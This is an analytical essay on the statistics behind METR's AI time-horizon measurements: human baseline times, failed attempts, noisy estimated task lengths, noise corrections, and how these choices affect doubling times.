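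To test the effect of the baseliners' ability, Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people whose abilities they were very confident in, with only the best time for each task that had at least two baselines, and with only the worst time. They describe their results as largely robust to their alternative methods, but they give no figures for these three. Comparing best and worst times also can't show whether the group that attempted a hard task was stronger than the group that attempted an easy one. For that, METR would need the same people's times on both kinds of task, adjusted for differences between individuals. Each person made only about four attempts, which is little data for such an adjustment.

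On RE-Bench, stronger baseliners raise the pass mark instead of shortening the measured task length. Unlike HCAST's baseliners, they could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues think this may have inflated the human scores. A pass mark that is too high makes recent models fail long tasks more often, which also lowers measured progress.

### Would specialists shorten the long tasks?

Witkin argues that METR's sample of baseliners is too small and too biased to represent professionals in general, let alone humans. He objects that METR did not choose them at random and that one person often supplied several of the times, so the times are not independent. He also rejects the reply that such flaws affect only the level of the horizons and not their growth rate. In his view, the pool had too few specialists and too many experienced engineers working outside their own field. Everyone needs a certain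 minimum of time for the shortest tasks, but a specialist might do a long task much faster. He therefore expects that a larger random sample would reduce the times for long tasks more than those for short ones, making the doubling time longer.

The size of the gap determines how much longer the doubling time would be. Witkin gives a hypothetical task that takes one of METR's baseliners five hours and a specialist one hour. If this fivefold gap applied to tasks at Claude Opus 4.5's horizon but not to those at GPT-4o's, the doubling time since 2024 would be about 204 days instead of 109, and the recent acceleration would disappear. Over the full series from GPT-2 to o3, a fivefold gap that grew gradually would raise the doubling time only from 207 days to about 258.

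Witkin's main evidence for a gap that large is the pull-request experiment, where contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers. His argument about doubling times requires the gap to grow with task length, but in this experiment it was largest on the 5-minute tasks and smallest on the 20-minute one. The experiment is inconclusive, because the maintainers were faster mainly because they knew the repository, while Witkin's argument is about expertise in a field. Someone who knows machine learning well may save little time on a small bug and days on a training run. Neither Witkin nor METR has completion times for specialists and generalists on the same short and long tasks.

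Kwa, in his note for METR, accepts that top engineers would be faster than METR's pool but puts consistency first. METR's method is consistent in that every model faces the same task lengths, so comparisons between models are fair. A stable doubling time also requires human times that are comparable across task lengths, but TH1's times came from staff for the shortest tasks, contractors for most of the others and researchers' estimates for some of the longest.

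In the comments under Witkin's article on Transformer, a reader suggested that he write down predictions of how much faster a differently paid sample would be, so that METR or another group could test them. Witkin said he would consider it. He also insisted that the graph should not change people's views at all, because it is too noisy to show how much or how fast AI is improving at software engineering. That goes too far for the long-run trend. To explain away the growth from two seconds to 110 minutes, the human times for the long tasks would have to be thousands of times too long compared with those for the short ones, and no group of professionals is that slow. A relative error of a factor of five could explain away the acceleration since 2024, and a test like the one the reader proposed could detect it if specialists and METR's usual contractors attempted the same tasks of 10 minutes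 and of 8 hours. If the specialists were twice as fast at both lengths, the measured time horizons would change but their growth rate would not. If they were twice as fast on the short tasks and ten times as fast on the long ones, Witkin would be right about the recent doubling time.

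## Turning several human attempts into one task length

Several people usually attempt each of METR's longer tasks. Their times can differ severalfold, and some never finish. METR has to decide which attempts count and how to average them, and these choices can change time horizons by a quarter to a half. These choices can also affect the doubling time, because people fail more often on long tasks.

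### From attempts to a length

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so the time people spend on failed attempts has no effect on it. For the HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues also removed attempts in which the baseliner broke the rules, for example by using AI tools that METR did not allow.

Kwa and colleagues give two totals for the attempts behind these lengths. In their main text, 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. In their appendix, 286 of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks did. Since the number of successes is the same, the other 98 or so attempts were probably on RE-Bench, where attempts get a score rather than a pass or fail. The success rate on HCAST would then be about 62%, not the 51% from dividing 286 by 558. The true rate may be a little higher, because some of the other 174 HCAST attempts may have been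 successes that METR removed for breaking the rules.

The 286 successful attempts cover 76 of the 97 HCAST tasks, an average of 3.8 per task. The other 21 tasks have estimated lengths.

If a task has no successful baseline, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with the help of an expert, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Kwa and colleagues made sure that each task had been completed by at least one person, but many of those people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so their times do not count as baselines.

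A single success can greatly affect a task's length because researchers estimate the length only when everyone fails. Suppose four people attempt a task. Three give up after eight hours and the fourth finishes in three, so the task's length is three hours. If the fourth had also failed, a researcher would have had to estimate the length, and would very likely have chosen more than three hours.

For the SWAA tasks, METR filtered the tasks as well as the attempts. It wrote 71 tasks without looking at how AI models performed, then dropped the five that more than one baseliner failed. People succeeded in 95% of attempts at the remaining 66, so how failed attempts are treated hardly matters for tasks of a few seconds.

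### Geometric or arithmetic mean

Kwa estimated in his note for METR that the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, would make task lengths about 25% longer than the geometric mean. The size of this gap depends on how much people's times differ. METR found that the logarithms of individual times for the same task have a standard deviation of 0.78, which means that people typically differ from the task's average by a factor of about 2.2. For log-normal times with a standard deviation s, the arithmetic mean of a very large group is larger than the geometric mean by a factor of

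e^(s²/2)

With s = 0.78 this is 1.36, a gap of 36%. In small groups the gap is narrower, because the geometric mean of a few times tends to come out slightly too high. With n attempts, the expected gap is about

e^((s²/2) · (1 − 1/n))

For the average of 3.8 successful attempts per task, this gives 1.25, which agrees with Kwa's 25%.

The arithmetic mean suits a company that wants to know how many paid hours an agent could replace, because the company would add up everyone's hours, including those of the slowest people. The geometric mean is closer to the time a typical person needs.

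Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean would lengthen short tasks more than long ones and make progress look slightly slower. METR saw no clear sign that the spread between people changes with task length, so where several people succeeded, the switch should lengthen short and long tasks by about the same factor. But it would not change the length of a task that has only one success or whose length was estimated, and both kinds are more common among long tasks.

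The switch has little effect on the doubling time. If it raised GPT-4o's 9-minute horizon on TH1 by 25% and left Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes unchanged, the two would be 4.7 doublings apart instead of five, and the doubling time since 2024 would be about 116 days instead of 109. The actual change would be smaller, since some tasks that take several hours have more than one successful baseline.

### Why RE-Bench tasks are all eight hours long

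RE-Bench tasks have no finishing point, so they all have a fixed length of eight hours, and the baseliners' average score is the pass mark. In one task, the baseliner writes a program that uses GPT-3.5 to solve Rust programming problems, and the score is the percentage of 175 unseen problems that the program solves.

When baseliners struggle, their low scores reduce the pass mark, whereas on HCAST their attempts would be left out.

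Eight hours also means something different here than it would for an HCAST task. If scores are spread evenly around the average, about half of the baseliners reach the pass mark within eight hours, so a typical person takes about that long to reach it. An eight-hour length for an HCAST task would only mean that the people who succeeded took about eight hours.

The match is worse when a few people do much better than the rest. Suppose five people score 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 60% on the Rust task. The average is 20%, which only one of them reaches. An agent that scored 15% would fail this supposedly eight-hour task even though it did at least as well as four of the five people. METR uses the logarithms of scores for several other RE-Bench tasks, such as those that measure how fast a program runs, which limits the influence of such outliers.

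All the RE-Bench tasks have the same length, eight hours, so a change in their pass marks would affect the success curve at a single point, but one that matters for recent models. METR reports that on four of the five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 passed in 0% to 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. The later model's credit for reliable success at eight hours depends on these pass marks. Slightly higher marks might have lowered its success rate, but METR does not report how far above them it scored.

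RE-Bench may also supply all the human data on tasks of eight hours or more. TH1 has six tasks of that length with human baselines and, by the count in Kwa and colleagues' appendix, six RE-Bench tasks. TH1.1 has five of each. If the two sets are the same tasks, as the matching counts suggest, then METR either fixed the length of every task of eight hours or more by rule or estimated it, rather than using measured completion times.

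### Why METR leaves out failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts for two reasons. Using them properly would have required enough baselines to estimate what share of people finish each task within any given time, and collecting that many would have been difficult. The researchers also wanted to exclude failures with causes that do not apply to AI models. Many baseliners seemed to lack the expertise for a task or gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were interrupted or got bored.

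Excluding people who lacked the expertise makes sense, because a task length is supposed to be the time that someone with the right background needs. The case for excluding people who were bored or interrupted is weaker. Someone who had to stop after six hours still needed more than six hours. If researchers leave out this attempt but keep one by a person who finished in two hours, the task will look shorter than it is.

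The filter lowers the estimated lengths of long tasks most, so Kwa and colleagues are less confident in those estimates. They expect the bias to be larger if people fail for reasons that also affect models, such as a task requiring guesswork.

METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. Suppose that people's times are log-normal with METR's spread of 0.78, that everyone who needs less than eight hours succeeds, and that everyone else stops at eight hours and fails. The table shows how the bias grows under these assumptions by comparing the true typical time for a task with the geometric mean of the successful attempts.

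| True typical time | Share of people who succeed | Geometric mean of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | over 99% | 1.0 hours |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

The filter makes almost no difference for tasks with a true length of up to two hours, but it cuts the measured length nearly in half at eight hours and by two thirds at 16 hours. From one hour to eight, the true length doubles three times but the measured length doubles only about 2.1 times, so an agent that made this much progress would seem to have improved 30% more slowly.

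People also gave up long before eight hours. When Kwa and colleagues scored the baseliners the same way as AI agents, people succeeded half the time on tasks of only about 1.5 hours. The filter therefore probably starts to shorten the estimated task lengths below the point shown in the table. But some of these failures came from people unsuited to the task, and excluding those failures does not introduce a bias.

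### One task, several possible lengths

Survival analysis has standard methods for using censored observations, in which statisticians know only that an event had not happened by a certain time. A failed baseline can count as a censored observation because the task takes that person longer than the time they spent. Kwa says in his note for METR that this treatment would increase the measured task lengths.

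Suppose one person completes a task in two hours, another completes it in four, and two others give up after six and eight hours. METR's rule uses only the two successful times. Their geometric mean is √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 hours, and their arithmetic mean is 3 hours.

The simplest way to include the failures is a constant-hazard model. The hazard, written r, is the rate at which people who are still working finish the task, and the model assumes that it is the same at every moment. The probability that someone is still working after t hours is then e^(−rt). Each success contributes r · e^(−rt) to the likelihood of the data, and each failure contributes e^(−rt), because all one knows is that the person had not finished by then. Multiplying the four terms gives

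r² · e^(−r(2 + 4 + 6 + 8)) = r² · e^(−20r)

This is largest when r is 2/20, or 0.1 per hour, because the four people produced two solutions in 20 hours of combined work. The median completion time is then (log 2)/0.1, or 6.9 hours, which is 2.4 times METR's figure.

Other reasonable assumptions give lengths in between:

| Treatment of the four attempts | Task length |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the two successes (METR's rule) | 2.8 hours |
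| Arithmetic mean of the two successes | 3.0 hours |
| Geometric mean of all four times, as if the failures had finished when they stopped | 4.4 hours |
| Median with censored failures, log-normal times with a spread of 0.78 | 5.9 hours |
| Median with censored failures, constant hazard | 6.9 hours |

If all four people were suited to the task and could eventually have finished it, the geometric mean of their completion times would be at least 4.4 hours, because the two who gave up would have needed more time than they spent. METR's 2.8 hours would then be too short, however much more time those two needed.

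However, the constant-hazard figure of 6.9 hours can be too long, partly because the model does not describe work on a task well. It assumes that a person still working is always equally likely to finish in the next ten minutes, even at the start, when they have yet to read the instructions. It also implies that everyone who stops would need another ten hours on average, however long they have already worked. If the two people who gave up were actually 12 minutes from a solution, the geometric mean of the four completion times would be 4.5 hours, and the constant-hazard figure would be about 50% too high.

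The correction also overestimates the task length when people fail because they have the wrong background. If the person who stopped after eight hours had never used the tools the task requires, their attempt should not count. The others worked for a total of 12 hours and produced two solutions, so the median falls from 6.9 to 4.2 hours. If neither of the two people who failed was suited to the task, METR is right to use only the successes.

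Early guesses, which METR's pay scheme may have encouraged, are less of a problem. In the constant-hazard model, a wrong answer submitted after ten minutes adds only ten minutes to the total working time, which barely changes the estimate.

The correction could also be too small. Censoring assumes that people who stop would have needed about as much additional time as those who carry on. If people tend to give up when they realise they are stuck, they would have needed longer, and even 6.9 hours would be too short. So the right length depends on why people stopped. Kwa and colleagues have screen recordings that could help show this, but their description of 50 of them does not count the reasons for failure.

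### What happens to the trend when human times are uncertain

The length assigned to a task with two failures in four attempts can change by a factor of more than two. The effect on a whole suite is smaller, because many tasks have few failures. ErnestScribbler measured the suite-wide effect in a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026.

The reanalysis treats task lengths as uncertain, whereas METR's own bootstrap keeps them fixed. It accounts for failed attempts, the uncertainty of averages based on few people, and the lengths that researchers estimated because nobody had succeeded. The code and its documentation are public. ErnestScribbler says that AI wrote practically all of the code and contributed some of the ideas for the analysis, so the results are worth comparing with other evidence.

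Including the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. Claude Opus 4.5's interval on TH1.1 was 170 to 729 minutes, and widening it by 14% on a logarithmic scale would give about 154 to 807 minutes. The change is modest, even though people's times differ a lot, because much of the difference averages out. With four successful attempts, the typical error in one task's length falls from a factor of 2.2 to about 1.5, and the success curve then combines many tasks. The result also fits METR's view that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty.

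ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, which moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error changes the level of the horizons but not their growth rate. METR's spread of 0.78 corresponds to a factor of 2.2, so the two estimates of how much people differ agree closely.

Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The constant-hazard model gives a rough check. Under this model, counting failures lengthens a task by the ratio of the hours people spent on failed attempts to the hours they spent on successful ones. HCAST had about 174 failed or excluded attempts and 286 successes, a ratio of 0.61, so the lengths would rise by 61% if failures lasted as long as successes on average. A rise of 28% to 47% would mean that failures lasted between about half and three quarters as long, which is plausible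 because many people gave up early.

If the horizons should be 28% to 47% longer, AI agents reached each horizon earlier than METR estimated. The difference is about two and a half to four months at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, and about one to two months at the faster rate since 2024.

The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Changing the long-run doubling time by 10% would require the lengths of the longest tasks to be wrong by a factor of about 2.2 relative to those of the shortest. Neither the choice of mean nor the 28% to 47% adjustment for failed attempts comes close to an error that large. The long-run result is therefore convincing regardless of the details of ErnestScribbler's code.

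A 10% change in the doubling time is easier to produce over the five doublings from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, where it takes an error of a factor of about 1.4 in the ratio of their horizons. The treatment of failures is the variation most likely to cause such a change, because people fail more often on long tasks. If counting failures raised GPT-4o's horizon by 28% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 47%, the doubling time since 2024 would fall from 109 days to about 105. If it raised only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, again by 47%, the doubling time would fall to about 98 days. In both cases METR's rule would understate recent growth, so counting failures would strengthen the evidence for an acceleration.

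The variation in estimated lengths also depends on task length, since most estimates are for long tasks. The possible bias from stronger baseliners on harder tasks depends on task length too, and ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data to test for it.

The success filter could have the opposite effect on the newest models. It shortens tasks with measured times, but it cannot directly shorten tasks of eight hours or more if METR estimated their lengths or fixed them by rule. In the example where everyone stops at eight hours, a task that really takes eight hours has a measured length of 4.3 hours, while a correct estimate would be eight. As an agent's horizon moves from the measured tasks to the estimated ones, it could therefore gain up to 0.9 doublings that do not reflect progress. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours on TH1.1, and Claude Opus 4.6, with about 12, are on either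 side of this boundary. The jump is probably smaller in practice, because researchers based their estimates partly on similar tasks with successful baselines, so those estimates would also be too short.

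## Noisy baselines and estimated durations on long tasks

For nearly all tasks of eight hours or more in METR's suite, the lengths are researchers' estimates, which are less accurate than timed attempts. Even random errors that are too high as often as too low make the strongest models' horizons too long. In an analysis dated 20 March 2026, METR measured the size of these errors and tried two corrections. One shortened Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by more than a third but hardly changed those of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

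### How far a recorded length is from the true one

METR assumed that each recorded time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and that this factor is log-normal. In logarithms, this is

log(recorded) = log(true) + σ · z

where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the errors. For a single baseline, σ is 0.78, the spread between people's times for the same task. For researchers' estimates, METR used tasks where a researcher had written down an estimate before baseliners completed the task. Comparing these estimates with the baselines gave a σ of 1.05.

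The middle 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so 80% of recorded times fall within a factor of e^(1.28σ) of the true length:

- Single baseline: e^(1.28 × 0.78) = e^1.00 ≈ 2.7
- Estimate: e^(1.28 × 1.05) = e^1.34 ≈ 3.8

METR rounds these factors to 3 for single baselines and 4 for estimates. If a task really takes four hours, 80% of single baselines would be between about 1.5 and 11 hours, and 80% of estimates would be between about 1 and 15 hours.

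Averaging reduces the noise in baselines. The geometric mean of n successful attempts has an error of 0.78/√n, so with four successes σ falls to 0.39 and the 80% factor to about 1.6. A task usually has only one estimated length, so the error of an estimate can't be reduced this way. An estimate has a variance of 1.10, compared with 0.61 for a single baseline, so it provides slightly more than half as much information.

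The comparison treats the baselines as exact, so it counts their errors as errors in the estimates, which would make 1.05 too high. But METR could only make it on tasks that somebody had completed. The suite relies on estimates for tasks that everyone failed or nobody attempted. Researchers may judge those tasks less accurately, so 1.05 may be too low for them.

### Why random errors lengthen the longest horizons

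Balanced errors in task length can bias a horizon. For example, suppose a suite has 32 tasks that take four hours, 16 that take eight hours, 8 that take 16 hours and none that take longer. Researchers record the correct length for half the tasks in each group, twice the true length for a quarter and half the true length for the last quarter.

The suite now seems to contain eight 16-hour tasks, but four of them really take eight hours. It also seems to contain two 32-hour tasks, which really take 16. An agent that completes every eight-hour task and no 16-hour task has a true 50% horizon of about 11 hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. But it succeeds at half of the tasks recorded at 16 hours, so its measured horizon is 16 hours, about 40% too long.

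Tasks that really take 32 hours, some of them recorded at 16, would offset the error, but the suite has none. METR gives the general reason, which is that extreme values in noisy data are likely to be exaggerated. A formula shows how much this depends on the quality of the data. If the true lengths in a suite are log-normal, with a typical length m and a standard deviation s in logarithms, then the typical true length of a task recorded at length r is

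m · (r/m)^k, where k = s² / (s² + σ²)

Without errors, k is 1 and the recorded length is right. The larger the errors, the closer the true length is likely to be to the typical task's length. The table assumes that m is one hour and s is 1.5, so about two thirds of tasks take between 13 minutes and 4.5 hours.

| Recorded length | True length, from four baselines | True length, from one baseline | True length, from an estimate |
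|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.7 hours | 3.0 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 8 hours | 7.0 hours | 5.1 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 16 hours | 13 hours | 8.9 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 30 hours | 24 hours | 15 hours | 9.8 hours |

The exact values depend on the assumed spread, and a suite with more long tasks would need smaller corrections, but the columns would still differ. With four successful baselines, the corrected length of a 16-hour task stays close to its recorded length, while a task estimated at 16 hours more likely takes well under ten.

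The bias is reversed for short tasks, and a task estimated at 15 minutes would typically take 24. This lowers 80% horizons because when an agent fails a one-hour task recorded as 20 minutes, the fitted curve makes it look unreliable at 20-minute tasks. METR found that noise lowers the 80% horizon for models in general but raises the 50% horizon mainly for the strongest ones.

All of this assumes that recorded lengths scatter evenly around the true ones. This is reasonable for baselines, but estimates could behave differently, because a researcher who is unsure about a task may already choose a number closer to the typical length. If the true lengths scatter evenly around the estimates instead, a task estimated at 16 hours takes 16 hours on average and needs no correction. Tasks with both an estimate and baselines could help settle this. If researchers already allow for their uncertainty,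 the highest estimates should be about right on average. Otherwise, baseliners should usually finish the tasks with the highest estimates sooner than estimated.

Models with horizons in the middle of the suite are much less affected, because the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of their horizons, most of them with baselines, and overestimated lengths largely offset underestimated ones. The random-noise test in the 2025 paper found little effect for the same reason, since the best model at that time had a horizon of under two hours.

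### Capping long tasks at eight hours

METR's simpler correction caps task lengths at eight hours. METR considers this conservative because it believes several of the tasks do take at least that long. The cap shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, or 0.15 to 0.23 doublings. Older models' horizons and the 80% horizons changed less.

Some horizons stayed above eight hours even though the capped suite had no tasks longer than that. This is possible because the models succeeded at more than half of the tasks near the cap, so the fitted curve falls to 50% only beyond the longest task. METR concludes that egregious overestimates of the long tasks' durations do not drive the long horizons.

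That conclusion holds for extreme errors, such as an eight-hour task recorded at 30 hours. The cap doesn't correct smaller ones, such as METR's example of a two-hour task recorded at six. It also doesn't test whether the tasks now set to eight hours really take that long. If many of them take four, the capped suite still overstates the horizons of models that solve them. The reduction of 10% to 15% could therefore be much too small. It could also be too large, because the cap shortens tasks that really take more than eight hours.

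### Adding noise to estimate its effect

The other correction, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), covers tasks of all lengths. METR can't remove the errors from its task lengths, but it can add more and see how the horizons respond. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a noise level λ and make 200 copies of the data with additional random errors in the task lengths. The added variance is λ · 0.78²/n for a task with n successful baselines and λ · 1.05² for an estimated one. The SWAA tasks, which take seconds, stay as they are.
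2. Fit the success curve to each copy and calculate the horizon. Then fit the formula e^(cλ) to the ratio between these horizons and the original one, where c measures how sensitive the model's horizon is to noise.
3. Set λ to −1 and calculate the horizon without noise, which is the original horizon multiplied by e^(−c).

The choice of −1 works because the variances of independent errors add. The original data contain one unit of noise variance, so the copies contain 1 + λ units, which would be zero at λ = −1.

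METR's correction shortened Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that c is about 0.45, so adding one unit of noise lengthens the horizon by 57% on average.

With about as much added noise as the data already contain, 95% of the simulated horizons lay between no change and an increase of 150%. Reversing a 150% increase means dividing by 2.5, a reduction of 60%. METR therefore can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%, which would put Opus 4.6's true horizon between 4.8 and 12 hours.

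The result also depends on the formula used to extrapolate. If each unit of noise added the same number of hours rather than multiplying the horizon by the same factor, removing one unit would leave a horizon of about five hours. A constant factor is the more natural assumption, because subtracting hours could eventually produce a negative horizon. METR can't check either formula, because it has no data with less noise than the original.

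METR repeated the correction with other success curves. One allows for a failure rate of 0.5% even on the easiest tasks, another uses the Weibull curve from survival analysis, and a third gives all models the same slope. The uncorrected values in the last three rows are approximate and were calculated from METR's percentages.

| Success curve | Opus 4.6 before correction | After correction | Change |
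|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Logistic with 0.5% failure rate | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | −37% |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | −39% |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | −6% |

The horizon estimates from the four curves differ by a factor of about 1.4 before the correction and 1.15 after it. This somewhat supports a horizon of seven to eight hours, though all four estimates rely on the same noise levels and extrapolation method. The correction failed with a fifth curve, a flexible local regression, because the curves fitted to some of the noisier copies of the data never crossed 50%.

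The shared-slope row also suggests how noise lengthens the horizon. Errors in task length make the tasks an agent can and can't do harder to separate by length, which flattens its success curve. For a model that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When Opus 4.6 is fitted with the same slope as all the other models, its curve can't flatten much, so the noise has little effect.

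The 80% horizons fit this explanation. Correcting for noise raised Opus 4.6's 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 76. Its 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon before the correction and about six times afterwards. Kwa and colleagues had found ratios of four to six for earlier models, so the correction makes Opus 4.6's curve more like those of earlier models. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, so noise is not the only possible cause.

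For models in general, METR roughly guesses that the 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, though anything from 0% to 50% is possible. If noise shortens all of them by a similar factor, it lowers the 80% trend without changing its doubling time.

### The correction bends the recent end of the trend

METR found that noise in the task lengths had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. A correction that leaves those models in place and moves the newest ones down makes recent growth slower. For Opus 4.6, it removes

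log₂(719 / 458) ≈ 0.65 doublings

where 719 and 458 are the horizons in minutes before and after. Opus 4.6 would then be where the trend since 2024, with a doubling every 89 days, had put the leading models about two months earlier.

The effect on the doubling time depends on how far back the comparison goes. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, METR measured about 5 minutes for GPT-4o on TH1.1, and GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours. The table shows the doubling time from each of these models to Opus 4.6, calculated from only the two endpoints.

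| Starting model | Doublings to Opus 4.6 | Doubling time as measured | After a 36% reduction | After a 60% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 14.4 | 5.8 months | 6.1 months | 6.4 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 7.2 | 2.9 months | 3.2 months | 3.6 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.0 | 3.0 months | 4.4 months | 8.8 months |

The long-run trend hardly changes. METR's central correction raises the doubling time since GPT-4o by about 10%, and the largest correction METR can't rule out raises it by less than a quarter. Either way, it stays far below the seven months of the long-run trend. These figures use only the first and last models. A line fitted to all the models would change even less, because the horizons of most models in between stay the same.

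In the six months after GPT-5, however, the noise matters a great deal. METR's range of possible doubling times includes three months, which would be as fast as the trend since 2024, and nine months, which would be slower than the long-run trend. The human times for long tasks are too uncertain to show which is closer to the truth.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reached a similar conclusion from METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, which ran from 5 to 66 hours. He thought the model's position above the trend line had helped create the impression that progress was accelerating, and that nobody could say whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

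The corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes lies inside this interval, but the interval does not account for the noise in task lengths. ErnestScribbler's intervals, which are 14% wider, include some of the uncertainty from this noise. Widening the interval, however, would still leave the best estimate at 12 hours, which METR's analysis suggests is too high.

SIMEX also corrects only for random errors. If researchers as a group tend to overestimate how long the long tasks take, or to underestimate it, as Tom Cunningham worried, the corrected horizon still contains that shared error. An underestimate of the right size could cancel the whole correction.

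### What more long baselines would settle

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR has human times for only five of them. Those five may all be RE-Bench tasks, whose length is a fixed time limit.

Estimates are much rarer among shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, who refitted METR's data with a flexible curve, report that an expert's estimate replaces measured human time for 29% of the suite's 228 tasks, or about 66. If 26 of these are long tasks, the other 40 or so are among the 197 shorter ones, about one in five. As an agent's horizon grows from one hour to twelve, it moves from a range where most task times were measured to one where most were estimated.

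More baselines for long tasks would reduce the random errors. Three successful attempts at a task would cut the σ of its length from 1.05 to 0.45, which would shrink both the correction and its uncertainty. More baselines would also reveal a bias shared by all the estimates, which statistical analysis of the existing data cannot do.

METR would not need to time every long task to find a large bias. Suppose it obtained three successful baselines for each of ten long tasks and compared them with the estimates. By METR's own noise figures, the error in one task's ratio of measured to estimated length would be

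√(1.05² + 0.78²/3) ≈ 1.14

in logarithms. Averaged over ten tasks this falls to 0.36, and a 95% interval would extend by a factor of about two in each direction. Ten tasks could therefore reveal whether the estimates are more than twice too long or too short on average. With all 26 tasks, the factor would be about 1.5.

The baseliners would have to be allowed to work for more than eight hours, the most that METR paid for on a task in its earlier rounds. Otherwise, counting only successful attempts would make a 12-hour task look too short. If half of the attempts succeeded and attempts averaged 12 hours, getting three successes on each of ten tasks would take 720 hours of work, over a quarter of the hours that all of TH1 took. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR's contractors earned, this would cost $36,000 to $72,000 before bonuses. Kinniment and colleagues return to difficulty estimation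 and baselining in an appendix to METR's November 2026 update, which came with its newer suite, TH2.

Timing people on the long tasks would directly test the growth in time horizons since GPT-5. If people took half as long as estimated, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about six hours instead of twelve, and horizons would have doubled once instead of twice in the six months between the two models. Better human times would still leave the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR says is often a factor of two in either direction, and TH1.1 would still have no tasks longer than 30 hours.

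## Scoring humans on the same curve as agents

METR judges agents against the same threshold at every task length, a 50% success rate. Human baseliners failed many of the longer tasks, so people don't reach that threshold at every length either. One alternative is to fit a success curve to people too and measure the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than they are. This changes both the measured time horizons and their growth rate.

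### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues fitted such a curve in an appendix and found that their baseliners had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, and it seems natural that a person given x hours would have a horizon of x hours. Taken at face value, the result meant that the best models would overtake people in under seven months. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already passed the 1.5-hour mark.

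Kwa and colleagues think the figure is artificially low for the same reasons that they leave failed attempts out of task lengths. The main reason is that the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. The researchers therefore warn that the human horizon is not directly comparable with a model's.

The fitted curve gives some support to this view. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong from early 2026, puts the human horizon at 98 minutes and gives the curve's slope. Together, these imply that people reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about eight minutes or less. Professionals with five years' experience are unlikely to fail one in five eight-minute tasks because they lack the ability or run out of time.

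Eight hours is probably too high, though, because counting only successful attempts makes long tasks look shorter. In the earlier example where everyone stops at eight hours, tasks that people complete half the time have a measured length of 4.3 hours. Fully motivated baseliners might therefore have had a horizon of about four hours on METR's scale. Giving up early and lacking the right background would then have to explain the remaining factor of about 2.6.

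### Where the two curves cross

The LessWrong post proposes a human-relative horizon, the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the baseliners' curve. Below that length the agent is more reliable than the people, and above it the people are more reliable. If h and β describe the agent's curve, and h_H and β_H the human one, the curves cross at the length t* where

β · (log h − log t*) = β_H · (log h_H − log t*)

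Solving for t* gives

log t* = log h + (β_H / (β − β_H)) · (log h − log h_H)

The crossing point thus lies beyond the agent's 50% horizon. The distance in doublings equals the agent's lead over the humans, also in doublings, times a multiplier that depends only on the two slopes. This multiplier grows without limit as the agent's slope approaches the humans' slope.

Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.4, meaning their log-odds of success fall by 0.4 each time the task length doubles. The table gives the crossing point for five hypothetical agents.

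| Agent's 50% horizon | Agent's slope | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 12 hours |
| 3 hours | 0.5 | 48 hours |
| 6 hours | 0.6 | 96 hours |
| 6 hours | 0.5 | 1,536 hours |
| 6 hours | 0.4 | never |

The third agent has the same slope as the first and twice the 50% horizon, but its crossing point is eight times as long. The second agent has the same 50% horizon as the first, but its flatter curve makes the crossing point four times as long. If an agent improves in both ways, its crossing point rises from 12 hours to 1,536, while the 50% horizon, which METR measures, only doubles. Once the agent's curve has the same slope as the human curve, the agent is ahead at every task length.

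### A doubling time of 1.9 months

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.58, compared with 0.39 for the baseliners. The curves cross at 269 minutes, so GPT-5 is more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. By the post's calculations, this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months across the leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

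Most of this difference would exist even if agents' curves had not flattened. With slopes of 0.58 and 0.39, the crossing point doubles about three times for each doubling of the 50% horizon, which alone would shorten a doubling time of 6.8 months to about 2.3 months.

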